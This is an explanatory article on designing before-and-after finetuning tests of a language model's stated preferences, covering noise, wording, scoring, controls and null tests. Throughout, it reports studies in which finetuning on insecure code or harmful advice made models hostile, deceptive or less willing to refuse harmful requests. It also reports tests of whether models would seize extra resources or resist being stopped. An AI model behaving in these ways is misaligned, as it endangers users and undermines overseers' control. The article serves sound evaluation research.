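# Measuring a Language Model's Preferences Before and After Finetuning: Separating Real Change from Prompt Wording and Sampling Noise

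## What a before-and-after preference test measures, and how noise can look like a change

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to give it some skill or manner. Companies finetune models for customer service, legal research or medical triage, and researchers finetune them to find out how training affects behaviour that the examples don't cover. One such behaviour is how a model answers when asked what it prefers. To see whether finetuning has changed this, researchers ask the starting model (the model before finetuning) and the finetuned model the same questions and compare their answers.

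Even when a model hasn't changed, two sets of its answers will differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, imagines a study in which a finetuned model's rate of misaligned answers has risen from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how much the rate would have differed between two runs of the same model. Kaplan complains that most published work on such drift gives single rates without the error analysis needed to answer this.

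In a hypothetical example, a company finetunes a model on customer-support transcripts, and someone wants to know whether the model now says it prefers creative tasks to technical ones. The test has 40 questions, each offering a choice between a creative task, such as writing a limerick about a lighthouse, and a technical one, such as finding the error in a script that converts dates. Each question has 6 wordings that are meant to ask the same thing. The starting model and the finetuned model each reply 10 times to every wording, which gives 2,400 replies per model.

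### Why one question has many answers

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token it knows, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before the model computes the next set. One complete reply to one wording of a prompt is also called a sample. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 60% and B 40%, ten samples will contain six As on average, but may well contain four or eight.

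A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one flattens them. A 60% chance of A at temperature 1 becomes about 69% at 0.5 and 55% at 2. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer here is always A. As Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. At temperature zero, a 51% leaning toward A gives the same output as a 99% leaning, and a finetune that raises the probability of A from 49% to 51% looks like a complete reversal.

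A model's answer to a question is a probability distribution, and each reply is one draw from it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), for example, treats travel recommendations as probabilities spread over a list of destinations. Sometimes researchers can read the distribution directly. *Social Priors* (2026), which offers models choices among 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, uses the probabilities of the two option letters at the first token of the reply, so it needs no repeated draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this where possible because it removes the random part of each score. This method fails when the model reasons at length before answering, and some providers do not release token probabilities. In those cases, researchers must estimate the distribution by drawing many replies and counting the answers.

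### The quantity being estimated

"A", "the limerick, please" and "I'd go for the poem" can all express the same choice, so the probability to measure is the total across every reply with that meaning. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, formally defined this total for a survey of 28 models on moral dilemmas. They estimated it by sampling repeatedly at temperature 1 and sorting each reply into one of the possible actions. The scorer is the rule, person or model that sorts the replies.

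Questions vary in form, as replies do. Scherrer and colleagues therefore put each dilemma in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in either order, and averaged the probabilities. They gave each form equal weight but acknowledged that this was a choice. Nobody knows how often real users phrase a question each way, and different weights can lead to different conclusions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same definition with the same equal weights.

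The same definition fits the creative-versus-technical test. Write p(q, w) for the probability that a model gives the creative answer to question q in wording w. With 40 questions and 6 wordings there are 240 such probabilities, and

stated preference = (sum of all 240 values of p(q, w)) ÷ 240

change = stated preference of the finetuned model − stated preference of the starting model

We can only estimate p(q, w) from the ten samples, and the estimate is always a multiple of 10%.

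An average across wordings doesn't show how much the results differ between them. A stated preference of 50% can come from even odds under all six wordings, or from a creative answer every time under three and a technical answer every time under the other three. In the second case, repeated samples from any one wording agree perfectly, so a researcher who used a single wording would report a firm preference whose direction depended on that wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) documents this kind of behaviour in a task where models select genes from experimental data. Each prompt gave highly stable output from run to run, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different selections.

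The result also depends on which 40 questions were chosen. "It prefers creative tasks" is a claim about creative and technical tasks in general, and the 40 questions are only a sample of those, so another 40 would have given a somewhat different result. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, separates a model's performance on a test's fixed questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model ever varies its answers, the random choice of questions produces a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is no evidence of a real difference.

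A before-and-after preference test measures what a model says it prefers. It cannot settle whether the model "really" has preferences, and Scherrer and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether language models have agency at all. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead studied what models choose when they have to act on the choice, by making 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. They defined a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which let them leave consciousness aside. What a model says and what it chooses may differ. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract and, separately, the values that their decisions in concrete dilemmas favoured. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.2 when every question forced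 a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions with "equal preference" or "depends", so the size of the gap depended partly on the method. Predicting how a model will behave from a change in its stated preferences therefore requires other evidence.

### How often chance alone produces a change

Suppose finetuning on the support transcripts had no effect, and that for some wording the model gives the creative answer half the time, both before and after. If a researcher draws one reply from each model, there are four equally likely pairs of answers. The answers differ in two of those pairs, so half of such comparisons will show a "change".

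Even with ten samples from each model, noise alone often produces a large gap. Suppose both models give a creative answer half the time. The difference between their counts then follows the same binomial probabilities as the difference between ten and the number of heads in twenty fair coin tosses. The two sets contain the same number of creative answers 18% of the time and differ by one answer, or 10 points, 32% of the time. In the remaining 50% of comparisons, the gap is 20 points or more. It is 30 points or more in 26% of all comparisons and 40 or more in 12%.

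Sampling noise is greatest when the model is equally likely to give either answer. If it gives the creative answer 95% of the time, a gap of 20 points or more appears in only about 11% of comparisons. But a test designed to detect movement in either direction will tend to use the noisier questions, on which the starting model is undecided.

The full test contains 240 of these ten-against-ten comparisons. If the model were equally likely to choose either option in every comparison and the finetuning had no effect, about 120 comparisons would still show a gap of at least 20 points, and about 63 a gap of at least 30. Anyone who looks through the list for striking changes will therefore find plenty, including some that seem easy to explain by the finetuning. The average over all 2,400 replies is much steadier. Under the same assumptions, it would move by 3 points or more in only about 4% of repeats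 of the full before-and-after test.

Kaplan measured this kind of noise on real models with a null test, which compares two independent sets of replies from the same model, so the true difference is zero. The test used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task did not need. Across 40 versions of two models, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The usual statistical test would have wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, close to the 5% false-positive rate it allows by design.

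### What else can pass for an effect of training

More samples shrink sampling noise and leave every other source of error where it was.

Wording is the source of noise most likely to mislead, because its effect can be negligible or very large. *AfriSyCo* (2026) studies whether models go along with an answer that the prompt endorses. In its test in Twi, a language of Ghana, a paraphrase lowered the rate at which the model Qwen3-8B chose the target answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. In a safety test that Messing analysed, by contrast, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) may explain part of this difference. Over five versions of each prompt, scores on a self-report questionnaire varied by 9.3%, and decisions in concrete scenarios by 2.5%. Asking a model what it prefers is much closer to the questionnaire. Using identical wordings before and after finetuning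 guards against mistaking a change in wording for a change in the model, but finetuning can also move the answer more under some wordings than under others. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) tests for this by giving the same model a fixed set of paraphrases before and after training.

The order of the options can matter just as much. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the base model OLMo 2 had to decide whether a human or an AI had written a text. On short chats, it answered "AI" 89% of the time with the options in one order and 0% of the time with the order reversed. Wang and colleagues also found large position biases in several of their 20 models. If the creative task is always listed first, a finetune that only makes the model more likely to name the first option will look like it strengthened a preference for creative tasks.

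Settings outside the model's weights, such as the prompt language and the machine running the model, also change its answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating the questions into English changed eight models' answer profiles by about 0.20 on average. Kaplan's unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

The scorer can also add noise. Three AI judges rated the replies in Messing's safety test, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, mostly on borderline replies. Kaplan's scorer, which sorted replies into a few clear categories, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 of them twice. That repeatability is reassuring, but scoring replies twice would not reveal a scorer that consistently mislabels replies in the clipped style a model has picked up from support transcripts.

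Finetuning on any content can disturb a model's behaviour. To measure this effect, researchers train a control finetune by training the same starting model in the same way on matched data that lack the content under study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 control finetunes, and their average shift in misaligned behaviour was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the finetunes on harmful data. The exception was a control trained on harmless, secure code, which shifted by 0.275, more than the average harmful finetune. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, before and after finetuning, and count an increase only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that benign finetuning causes in the same model.

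Finally, the result can depend on chance in a single training run. A random seed typically sets details such as the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data with a new seed ends with slightly different weights. Kaplan repeated a few finetunes with new seeds and got results that agreed within their margins of error. In Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, models trained identically except for the seed differed from each other more often than chance would explain on one question-answering test, and less often on another. The company in the example has only one finetuned model, and it cannot tell from that model's replies, however many it collects, whether a second run on the same transcripts would have moved the answers the same way.

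## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

The company in the example has to choose the format of its 40 questions and decide what counts as an answer before it samples any replies. Either decision can create an apparent change or hide a real one. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, in five formats. One format asked for a choice between two outcomes, and another asked for the rate at which one outcome trades against another. Only 12.4% of the variance between models would carry over to a different format. The other 87.6% was specific to particular combinations of model, format and outcome. Chance explains some of that 87.6%, but in artificial data with no format effect, the corresponding share was below 36.5% in 95% of cases. These results cover five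 of the eight models, because the other three gave too few usable answers to be analyzed.

A difference between a starting model and its finetuned version may appear in one question format but not in another. Formats sometimes agree. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, and rating three strategies from 1 to 5 gave largely the same pattern as choosing one of them. But nobody can tell in advance whether formats will agree on a new set of questions, which is a reason to ask at least some of them in a second format.

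### What each format measures

The test in the example uses forced choice, meaning that each question names two tasks and asks the model to pick one. This measures how often the model picks each task, but it hides indifference, because a model with no preference must still pick one and may do so out of habit. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that models favour particular option letters whatever the options contain. Finetuning can change this habit without changing the model's preferences, as it can with the effect of option order. Researchers also disagree about how forced choice distorts results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews some work that found stronger cultural effects when models could answer freely and other work that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

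Forced-choice questions can be scored from the probabilities of the option letters, without sampling. *From Retrieval to Weights* warns that the most probable first token often differs from the answer the model goes on to write, and that the mismatch grows as models get worse at following instructions. A finetune that weakens instruction-following could therefore change the token probabilities without changing the written answers. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared token probabilities with 30 sampled replies on a personality questionnaire, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.999 for the seven models with available token probabilities. It takes little compute to have both the original and finetuned models write out answers to a few dozen questions and check whether these match their token probabilities.

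With a rating scale, the model rates one task at a time, for example how much it would like to write the limerick, from 1 to 5. The ratings measure how strong a preference is and allow the model to like both tasks equally. They don't show what the model would give up, since it can give every task a 5. Agents in support transcripts often say they are delighted to help, so a model trained on those transcripts may well rate everything higher. The company would then have to compare the gap between creative and technical ratings before and after finetuning, because the creative ratings would rise along with all the others.

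Ratings can also contradict choices. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had three models judge whether one business model was better than another, 20 times in each format. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" to the yes-or-no version but leaned toward "Yes" on a five-point scale and a 0-to-100 scale. In the 25-model questionnaire, ratings of direct statements and answers to scenarios about the same traits had an average correlation of −0.07, so a model's rank on one would not help predict its rank on the other.

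An open question with a one-word answer ("Name one task you would like to do next") measures which answer the model tends to give when the prompt offers no options. It doesn't show how the model ranks other answers, and many of the replies will be neither creative nor technical. Its main weakness after finetuning is sensitivity to vocabulary, since a model trained on thousands of support transcripts may answer "refunds" only because the word has become more probable. Small additions to the prompt can also change the answers. In 2026, Parikh asked 44 models to pick a word, and the most common answer made up 41% of the total. When the prompt also requested a reply in JSON, a structured data format, that share rose to 64%, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36.

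Open questions that ask for a number have a similar problem. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared votes on a proposed tax with answers to an open question about the highest acceptable tax. Claude Haiku voted for a tax of $3,000 every time, but its median answer to the open question never exceeded $1,650, even though its stated income was higher in that question. Letting the model reason before it named a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. A finetune that makes a model reason more or less before answering could change its answers in the same way.

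Free text is closest to how people talk to a model. The model answers a question such as "Which of these would you rather do, and why?" in its own words, and a scorer sorts the replies. These replies can include conditions and second thoughts that a multiple-choice letter can't express, but the results depend on how accurately the scorer sorts them. A later section covers scorer errors. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free-text and multiple-choice answers to questions with no determined preference. The answers differed significantly in about half of the comparisons, from 8 of 20 for one model to 11 of 20 for another.

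Finetuning changes free text most visibly in length and style. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a Qwen model to write plainer Korean. The median reply shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the share of replies with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%. The finetuned model also gave unprompted legal and risk warnings in financial conversations about 22 percentage points less often. When Han held reply length fixed, the gap was only 3 to 5 points at 400 characters or more and indistinguishable from zero at 200 or fewer. Han acknowledges that the logs cannot confirm which model produced these particular replies. If the company's scorer measures enthusiasm from the text, a model that has only learned to be brief will seem to have lost interest in limericks.

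Measuring which tasks a model does well is a poor substitute for any of these formats, because it mixes preference with ability. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by having six models select from 200 story ingredients instead of writing a story. The results still depended on the procedure. One category's share of the selections was 21 percentage points lower when models chose ingredients for all four story elements together than when they chose for one element at a time.

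### Adding "equal" and "cannot decide"

A neutral option lets researchers measure how often a model commits to a preference, which forced choice can't show. Mahajan and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, asked 24 models abstract questions about which of two values should take priority, covering every pair of 16 values in five wordings. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served certain values. When the abstract questions allowed "equal" and "depends", the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time, where forced choice had recorded a definite preference.

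Agreement between the two rankings rose when only the abstract questions had neutral options, as in the Llama result already described. When the dilemmas had them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This happened because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral replies out of the rankings, and some models gave so many of them in the dilemmas that little remained to rank. Across 16 models, those with greater general ability showed better agreement only when the abstract questions alone had neutral options (a correlation of 0.58, compared with −0.2 with no neutral options and −0.04 with neutral options in both).

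Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences that had been adding noise. That is plausible, but the same step is risky in a before-and-after test. If finetuning makes a model answer "depends" less often, its ranking will include pairs that the starting model's ranking left out. The two rankings can then differ even if the model hasn't reversed its answer on any pair.

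The effect isn't always large. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a "Skip" option to tests of social bias, and the models' preferences rarely moved by more than 5 points. A low rate of neutral answers also doesn't prove that a model's preferences are firm, because some models rarely choose the neutral option even when they should. In a task from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* where none of the other options was right, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 3% of the time. The company could use its two-option questions for the main result, then ask them again with "no preference" added and report each model's rate of neutral answers separately.

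### When a refusal looks like a preference

Suppose the starting model chooses A (the creative task) in 40 of 100 replies, chooses B (the technical task) in 40, and refuses in 20, saying it has no preferences. Support agents don't refuse such questions, and after finetuning all 20 refusals become choices of B.

| | A | B | No answer | A among all replies | A among answered replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
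| Starting model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Finetuned model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |

By one measure nothing happened to the creative task, and by the other it lost 10 points. Both are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

share of all replies = answer rate × share of answered replies

before: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

after: 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40

These counts don't show whether the model's leaning changed. If the starting model had answered all 100 times, it might have chosen A anywhere from 40 to 60 times, so the true change could be anything from zero to a fall of 20 points. Researchers should report A, B and no answer separately for each model, so that readers can work out either share.

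Han used this identity on Korean questions about social groups for which the correct answer was "unknown". Style training increased how often the model named a group anyway by an average of 0.82 points over three training runs, while control finetunes on the same prompts reduced it by 1.53 points. The stereotyped share of the answers barely changed. Han does not conclude that the model's leaning stayed the same, because training also changed which questions the model answered. For the same reason, a change in the share would not by itself show that the leaning had changed.

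These shifts are small, but Kaplan saw much larger ones. After finetuning on correct medical advice, a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and that of a Qwen model with reasoning off fell by 31. Neither comparison was planned. With reasoning on, the finetuned Qwen model also failed to answer some questions because it ran out of tokens. On 30% of the questions, it at least once reached its token limit before replying, which the unmodified model almost never did. Kaplan reported these failures separately from the main result.

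The way a question is asked affects how often a model refuses. In Hung's study, asking for an exchange rate produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, while using a scale described in words produced them 92.3% of the time. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that older models refused more when the prompt did not require an answer. In a task about offensive language, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under the loosest prompt. Requiring an answer produces more data but may replace honest refusals with arbitrary choices. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) criticises tests of bias for dropping refusals before scoring, which hides any change in them.

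Some replies dispute the premise of the question instead of answering it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied whether models abandon an answer when a user objects. Models appeared to do so 0.9% of the time under one wording and 25% to 30% of the time under three others, which omitted an explicit request to reconsider. When told that its friends disagreed, a model would explain that it had no friends, and the scorer counted this as abandoning the answer. A preference question that mentions a free afternoon could prompt the same kind of reply.

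A model can also give a valid answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small models 150 requests, each in five rewordings. Where the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single option, many rewordings produced conversational prose instead, even at temperature zero. Only about 22% of the replies to these reworded prompts contained the correct label, and about 78% fell outside the set of allowed answers. The type of task predicted the failure better than the model did. Programs that accept only an exact match score such replies incorrectly without any warning.

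Using the same wordings before and after finetuning doesn't remove this problem, because training may change how well the model keeps to the format. The support transcripts contain whole sentences and no bare letters. If 10 of the 40 replies that used to read "A" now read "I'd be happy to write the limerick!", a program that looks for the letter will report a fall from 40% to 30%. The requested format can even change the size of a real effect. Kaplan cites work by Dickson in which nine open models finetuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers twice as often when the prompt asked for a structured data format. The company should keep the full text of every reply and have someone read the ones its program can't sort.

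### Leaving room for the answer to move

If the starting model already picks the creative task 97% of the time, no finetune can raise that rate by more than 3 percentage points. This is a ceiling effect, and the matching limit on decreases near 0% is a floor effect. Rates near either end also tend to change less in the direction where there is room. For example, if finetuning multiplies the odds of the creative answer by 1.5 on every question, a rate of 50% rises to 60%, but 95% rises only to 96.6% and 5% only to 7.3%.

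Kaplan had this problem with a judge that rated replies from 1 to 7. In the control finetune of the reasoning model, 97% of the replies already scored 7, so a finer scale added almost nothing. The yes-or-no version of the test had the same limit, and Kaplan acknowledges that it could barely have measured a move toward better behaviour. Scores near a ceiling vary little from run to run, so it is easy to think a test is precise when it just has no room for higher scores.

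Questions that average 50% can still fail to show a modest change in the model's preference. If twenty questions always get the creative answer and twenty never do, the average is 50%, but such a change will not alter any of the answers. The company therefore needs to check each question separately by running a pilot on the starting model and keeping those that get the creative answer between, say, 20% and 80% of the time. Selecting questions this way increases sampling noise.

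The pilot replies shouldn't also serve as the "before" measurement. A question with a true rate of 90% will show 80% or less in ten pilot replies about 26% of the time. It would pass the filter, and its rate would then seem to rise when the company measured it again, even without training. Using fresh replies from the starting model for that measurement removes this error. When two dispositions seemed to move in a preliminary run, Kaplan took a similar precaution and wrote new questions for both. On one, the fall shrank from about 18 points to 12.

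### Rules to fix before seeing the data

The company has to choose its main outcome before it looks at the counts. Otherwise, as the table of refusals above shows, it could report either no change or a 10-point fall, and defend both. The natural choice is the stated preference as already defined, which counts creative answers as a share of all replies. The company should also report the technical and no-answer rates, but say in advance that they are secondary.

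The answer categories need the same treatment, including rules for ambiguous answers. "Both sound fun, but I'd go for the limerick" counts as a creative answer if the rule is to follow the final choice, but as a hedge if the rule is to accept only unqualified choices. Under Kaplan's strict categories, a reply counted as aligned only if it plainly declined the extra resources or accepted being stopped, and hedges counted against the model. A finetune that only made a model more cautious would therefore be scored as a loss of alignment.

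Researchers can record such decisions simply. Hung committed the analysis rules to the study's repository before the main run. One rule was to count a result as null if it was no larger than the results from artificial data with no effect. Hung concedes that committing the rules to a repository is weaker than registering the plan with an outside body. Kaplan fixed the main comparison before each experiment and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

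Models will still give unexpected replies, but researchers can handle them without rewriting the test. When models denied having friends, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* kept the same wordings and used a second round of scoring to separate those replies from real changes of answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) set a rule in advance to exclude indirect refusals, such as a model's admission that it had answered at random, and found that the main result held when those replies were included.

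Replies that misread the question need a separate rule. A support-trained model, asked which task it would rather do, may advise the user on which to do first. Kaplan's scorer had to put such replies into one of the ordinary categories, and the main analysis included them as scored. Kaplan then repeated the analysis without them, which removed between 24% and 30% of the paired replies from the Llama comparisons and between 10% and 17% from the comparisons of Qwen without reasoning. The large effects remained. For example, a 30-point fall in Qwen's aligned answers shrank only to 28 points.

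The 95% intervals for three marginal findings no longer excluded zero. The gain after finetuning on correct advice shrank from 5 points to 2.5, the fall after training on risky financial advice shrank from 6 points to 4.5, and the difference between server instances running the same unmodified model shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3.

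## Choosing which models to compare

After fixing its questions and scoring rules, the company has to choose which models to compare. Comparing only the models before and after finetuning mixes two effects, because the content of the transcripts and further training itself may each change what the model says it prefers. Even finetuning on correct medical advice, for example, made Kaplan's models refuse harmful requests less often, by up to 31 points. If Kaplan had finetuned only on harmful advice and compared the result with the starting model, the whole drop in refusals would have seemed to come from the harmful advice.

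### Subtracting the effect of being finetuned

To separate the two effects, the company trains a control finetune on the same number of ordinary conversations, with the same settings. Suppose the stated preference for creative tasks is 48% for the starting model, 57% for the finetuned model and 53% for the control. Then

effect of the content = (finetuned − starting) − (control − starting)

= (57 − 48) − (53 − 48) = 4 points

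The starting model's score appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels:

effect of the content = finetuned − control = 57 − 53 = 4 points

More than half of the 9-point rise also occurred after training on ordinary conversations. To isolate the effect of the transcripts' content, the company should compare the finetuned model directly with the control. The starting model's score, including its sampling noise, cancels out of this comparison as long as the company measures both models' changes from that same score.

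The subtraction assumes that further training has the same general effect in both finetunes and that the effect of the content adds to it. This is a fair approximation in the middle of the scale, but near 0% or 100%, one effect can bring the result so close to the limit that the other can't fully show.

Published results show that leaving out the control can also make an effect look too small. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models finetuned to write insecure code, meaning code with security holes, gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a control finetuned on secure code. Higher scores are better on all three of these tests:

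| Test | Starting model | Secure-code control | Insecure-code finetune | Insecure − starting | Insecure − control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% | −24.5 | −23.1 |
| General alignment | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% | −14.8 | −13.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | −12.0 | −19.5 |

The control's scores barely changed on the first two tests, so both comparisons give nearly the same answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the control gained 7.5 points, so comparing the insecure finetune with the starting model would miss more than a third of the 19.5-point gap between the finetune and the control. But that gap reflects the difference between two kinds of training data. If training on secure code itself makes a model more truthful, part of the gap comes from that benefit and not from harm done by insecure code.

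A control can also change the explanation of a result. In the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60 between starting score and change). But the starting score did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure finetunes (−0.15), which suggests that well-aligned models lose more from any finetuning, not just from insecure code.

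### What the control should have in common with the finetuned model

Betley and colleagues used two controls to test different things. Their main training set held 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with insecure code. One control used secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but presented it as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither control produced the broad misalignment, and Kaplan says the educational version had little effect.

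The secure-code control shows that finetuning on code is not enough by itself to make a model hostile, but the insecure code could still be the cause. The educational control tests that explanation, because the model still learns to write insecure code and only the apparent reason for writing it differs. Together, the two results suggest that the hostility comes from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

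The company has the same kind of choice. Comparison with a control trained on ordinary conversations would measure the effect of everything distinctive about support transcripts, including their subjects and the agents' cheerful manner. To test whether the manner alone matters, the company could train the control on the same transcripts with the agents' replies rewritten in a flat tone. If it suspects the subject matter instead, it should keep the manner and change the subject.

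Everything else should match as closely as possible, including who wrote the training examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, and then write a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after finetuning on either kind of wrong answer, but not after finetuning on the correct ones. The questions and their author were the same in every dataset, so neither can explain the difference.

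The same researchers found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of finetuning on harmless text written by people. The company's transcripts also come from people, so a control set written by a language model would be a poor match, because any difference between the two finetunes might come from the human writing rather than from customer support.

A perfect match is sometimes impossible. In a second experiment, on financial advice, Kaplan had risky answers to 6,000 questions but no prudent ones, so a different model wrote prudent answers of similar length and tone. Llama was 41 points less aligned after finetuning on the risky answers than after finetuning on the prudent ones. Kaplan acknowledges that the two sets may still differ in style. Such differences are unlikely to explain a 41-point gap, though they could easily explain a 4-point gap.

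Finetuning on harmless-looking data can also have strong effects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuning on secure code had a larger effect than the average harmful finetune. A researcher who used secure code as the only control would have concluded that harmful content does nothing. Two controls built from different harmless data are safer than one, if the budget allows.

### Why the starting model still takes the test

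The starting model's score drops out of the formula, but the company should still measure it. If the finetuned model and the control both rose from 48% to 60%, the difference between them would be zero even though the model the company's customers use had changed. Schreiber and Goldstein concede that their own measure, insecure minus secure, can hide damage done by the secure finetune, and some of their models did become less aligned after training on secure code.

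In Kaplan's results with reasoning on, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests before finetuning, 79% after training on correct advice (the control) and 62% after training on harmful advice. The total fall is 25 points. About 9 of those points also appeared in the control, and the other 16 are the difference between the two finetunes. Kaplan treats the 9-point fall as within the noise because the test has only 35 questions. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs the total fall, while the 16-point difference is the figure to use when deciding whether to remove the harmful advice from the training data.

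The change that both finetunes share can be larger than the change due to harmful content. Kaplan also measured how far the models' internal activity had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. Finetuning on correct advice moved Qwen in that direction without making its answers less aligned, and harmful content added about half as much movement again. If Kaplan had compared only the harmful finetune with the starting model, the shared movement, which was most of the total, would have looked like a sign of harm.

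Testing the starting model also shows which behaviour was already there. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before any further finetuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Without that baseline, a reader who saw a few such answers after finetuning could easily blame the new training data.

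### Kaplan's design and its null test

Kaplan's main experiment makes these comparisons with a design that other researchers can copy. It used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each of the 6,000 medical questions in the training data had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The control finetune used only the correct answers, the most harmful finetune used only the harmful ones, and other finetunes mixed the two. Only the share of harmful answers varied between finetunes, while the questions, training set size and training settings stayed the same. Every test session included the starting model.

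Before testing for subtler changes, Kaplan ran a positive control to check that the test could detect a change where one was likely. After training entirely on harmful advice, Qwen turned down unneeded resources or powers 12 points less often than the control model, even with reasoning on. If the test had shown no change here, later findings of "no difference" would have meant very little. Kaplan also asked the models medical questions that were not in the training data, to confirm that they had learned to give harmful advice. With reasoning off, the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to 54% of these questions.

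The company could do something similar by finetuning a copy of its model on conversations in which the assistant says outright that it would rather write poems than fix scripts. If the copy's stated preference for poems doesn't rise, the questions or the scorer need improvement.

For the null test, every model in Kaplan's study answered every wording twice. The test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different models and calculates the "change" between them. If the 95% confidence interval for that change excludes zero, it counts as a false alarm. There were 2 false alarms in 40 on the questions about extra resources, 1 in 40 on the questions about being stopped, and none in 40 on the harmful requests. Six or more out of 40 would have been a warning, since a sound method produces that many only about 1% of the time.

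A typical gap between the two sets was about 3 points, but the average was 0.6 because positive and negative gaps mostly cancelled. The near-zero average shows that the procedure isn't biased toward either set, and the typical gap measures the noise in a single comparison.

A company with three models can run only three null comparisons, too few to check a 5% error rate, but it can still check the size of the gaps. With 2,400 replies in each set, sampling noise alone should rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points. A gap of 6 points would mean that something other than sampling had changed between the sets, perhaps the server or a software setting.

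Passing a null test doesn't show that training content caused a change. The two sets of answers come from the same weights, and any error in the questions, wordings or scorer they share will affect both sets equally and leave the gap between them at zero.

The study is also a limited guide to preferences. It has one author, both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of the finetunes exist in only one version. Its questions are about whether a model would take extra resources, accept being stopped or help with a harmful request. Training might affect these behavioural tendencies differently from a preference for one task over another. Reusing the study's design is therefore safer than expecting effects of the same size.

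### Training on a series of doses

Comparing a control with one finetune can't show how the effect of finetuning varies with the proportion of harmful answers in the training data. Kaplan therefore trained Qwen on sets in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 7.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95%, 99% or 100% of the answers were harmful. Each set included all the harmful answers from the sets with lower percentages.

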